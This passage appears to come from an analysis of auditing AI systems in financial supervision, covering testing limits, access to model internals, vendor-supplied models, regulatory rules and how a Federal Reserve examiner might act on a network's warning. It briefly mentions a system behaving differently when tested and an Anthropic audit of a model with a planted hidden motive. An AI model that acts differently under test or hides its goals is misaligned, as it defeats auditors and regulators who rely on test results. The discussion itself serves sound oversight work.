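After 300 tests without a failure, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one in 100 cases would fail. This holds only if the tests resemble the cases the system will meet and the system does not behave differently when tested. The impossibility theorem also implies that good answers cannot guarantee that a system is honest.

An auditor can use documents to check other things, such as whether anyone validated the payment network before it began to issue warnings. If the central bank kept the inputs and the exact version of the network, the auditor can run it again and check that it produces 90 per cent. For a language model, the auditor may also need a record of the settings and random choices behind the answer.

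In the latest UK survey, firms reported stronger controls before a system went into use than afterwards, when monitoring and periodic reviews were much less common. An auditor might therefore find a thorough approval file from two years ago and almost nothing about the morning of the warning. Even complete documents describe what people intended a system to do and what they observed it doing, but not why it did it.

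An auditor needs access to the system's internals to test what contributed to a warning. With access to the activations, the auditor can use probes and, if they can also change the activations, run such tests. With the weights, the auditor can run the system on their own computers, without depending on the developer for each experiment, and can examine parts of the network that the developer did not offer.

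The result is still incomplete, and full access to a network is a poor substitute for a record of where its training data came from. In Anthropic's test with a planted motive, most audits failed even with tools that read the model's activations, but an ordinary search of the training data worked well.

### When the model belongs to a vendor

A bank that buys its AI usually cannot give an auditor access to the model's internals because it has no access itself. Vendors may be reluctant to explain how a proprietary model works or how they trained it. Legal 500 reports that for highly material systems from outside suppliers, 81 per cent of firms in the UK survey relied on vendor assurances and contracts. An auditor who reviews these documents is largely checking that the vendor gave assurances and that the bank kept a record of them.

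The model can also change after the audit. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record concerns among industry members that firms can see little of a model's design and have little control over updates, which vendors often introduce at short notice. If a model passes an auditor's 300 tests and the vendor replaces it a week later, the results are valid only for a version the bank no longer uses.

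Authorities have responded to this problem in different ways. According to BIS, the 2011 US guidance accepted that banks might have to rely more on varying a vendor model's inputs and comparing its results with benchmarks. Japan's principles accept that validation may have to rest on the best information available. The 2022 standards of the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates are stricter and prohibit a firm from considering a third-party model fit for purpose if it does not fully understand the model.

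Taken literally, the Emirati rule would exclude almost any large language model, since even their developers cannot fully explain them. Read less literally, it might require a bank to understand the model well enough for the task, which is roughly how Brunnermeier defines understanding. The rule has a clear advantage over the others because it makes the bank bear the consequences when a vendor does not explain its model.

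Contracts can close part of the gap. Lewis Silkin reports that firms negotiating AI contracts are paying more attention to audit rights, information about training data and model behaviour, and how vendors handle updates. A bank could ask the vendor to announce changes in advance and keep the old version available long enough for an auditor to repeat past decisions. It could also ask the vendor to let an independent specialist test the model's activations and report the findings without releasing the weights. A small bank may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. The three largest model suppliers account for 54 per cent of the relationships that UK firms reported, so a financial authority, or several banks acting together, might have a better chance.

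### The warning under US rules

Suppose the examiner works for the Federal Reserve. The April guidance is for banks, so it does not govern how the Federal Reserve validates its own payment network, but the examiner's managers could apply the same principles to the network.

Comparing the network with a simpler model would give validators some idea of whether its design is sound. Its record of past warnings might be short, and would be less useful if the rules of the central bank's overnight facility had changed since the network was trained. Validators might reasonably conclude in their report that the network is good enough to use for choosing which banks examiners should look at first, but not good enough to justify an order by itself.

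US law makes a similar distinction for other reasons. The Federal Reserve can ask a bank it supervises for extra reports without proving that anything is wrong, so the warning is enough to justify requesting daily cash figures. To force the bank to change its practices, the Fed generally has to serve a notice stating the facts behind the alleged violation or unsafe practice, which the bank can contest at a hearing. In an emergency, a temporary order can take effect immediately, but the bank has ten days to ask a court to set it aside.

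If the daily figures show that the bank depends on three overnight lenders and that all three have withdrawn, the examiner can put those facts in the notice instead of a 90 per cent probability, which is not a fact about what the bank has done. The bank can dispute these facts, and a judge can follow them without knowing about neural networks. The AI system has then provided a lead, like a tip from an informant, and nobody has to explain its internal world model in court.

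This route fails if the network is right for a reason that nobody can find. The examiner requests the figures, sees nothing unusual and has no grounds for an order, while the network still gives 90 per cent. The examiner can keep asking for reports, look more closely at the bank's collateral and prepare for an emergency loan. Each step carries some risk of starting a run, and the examiner would have to take that risk based on the network's record.
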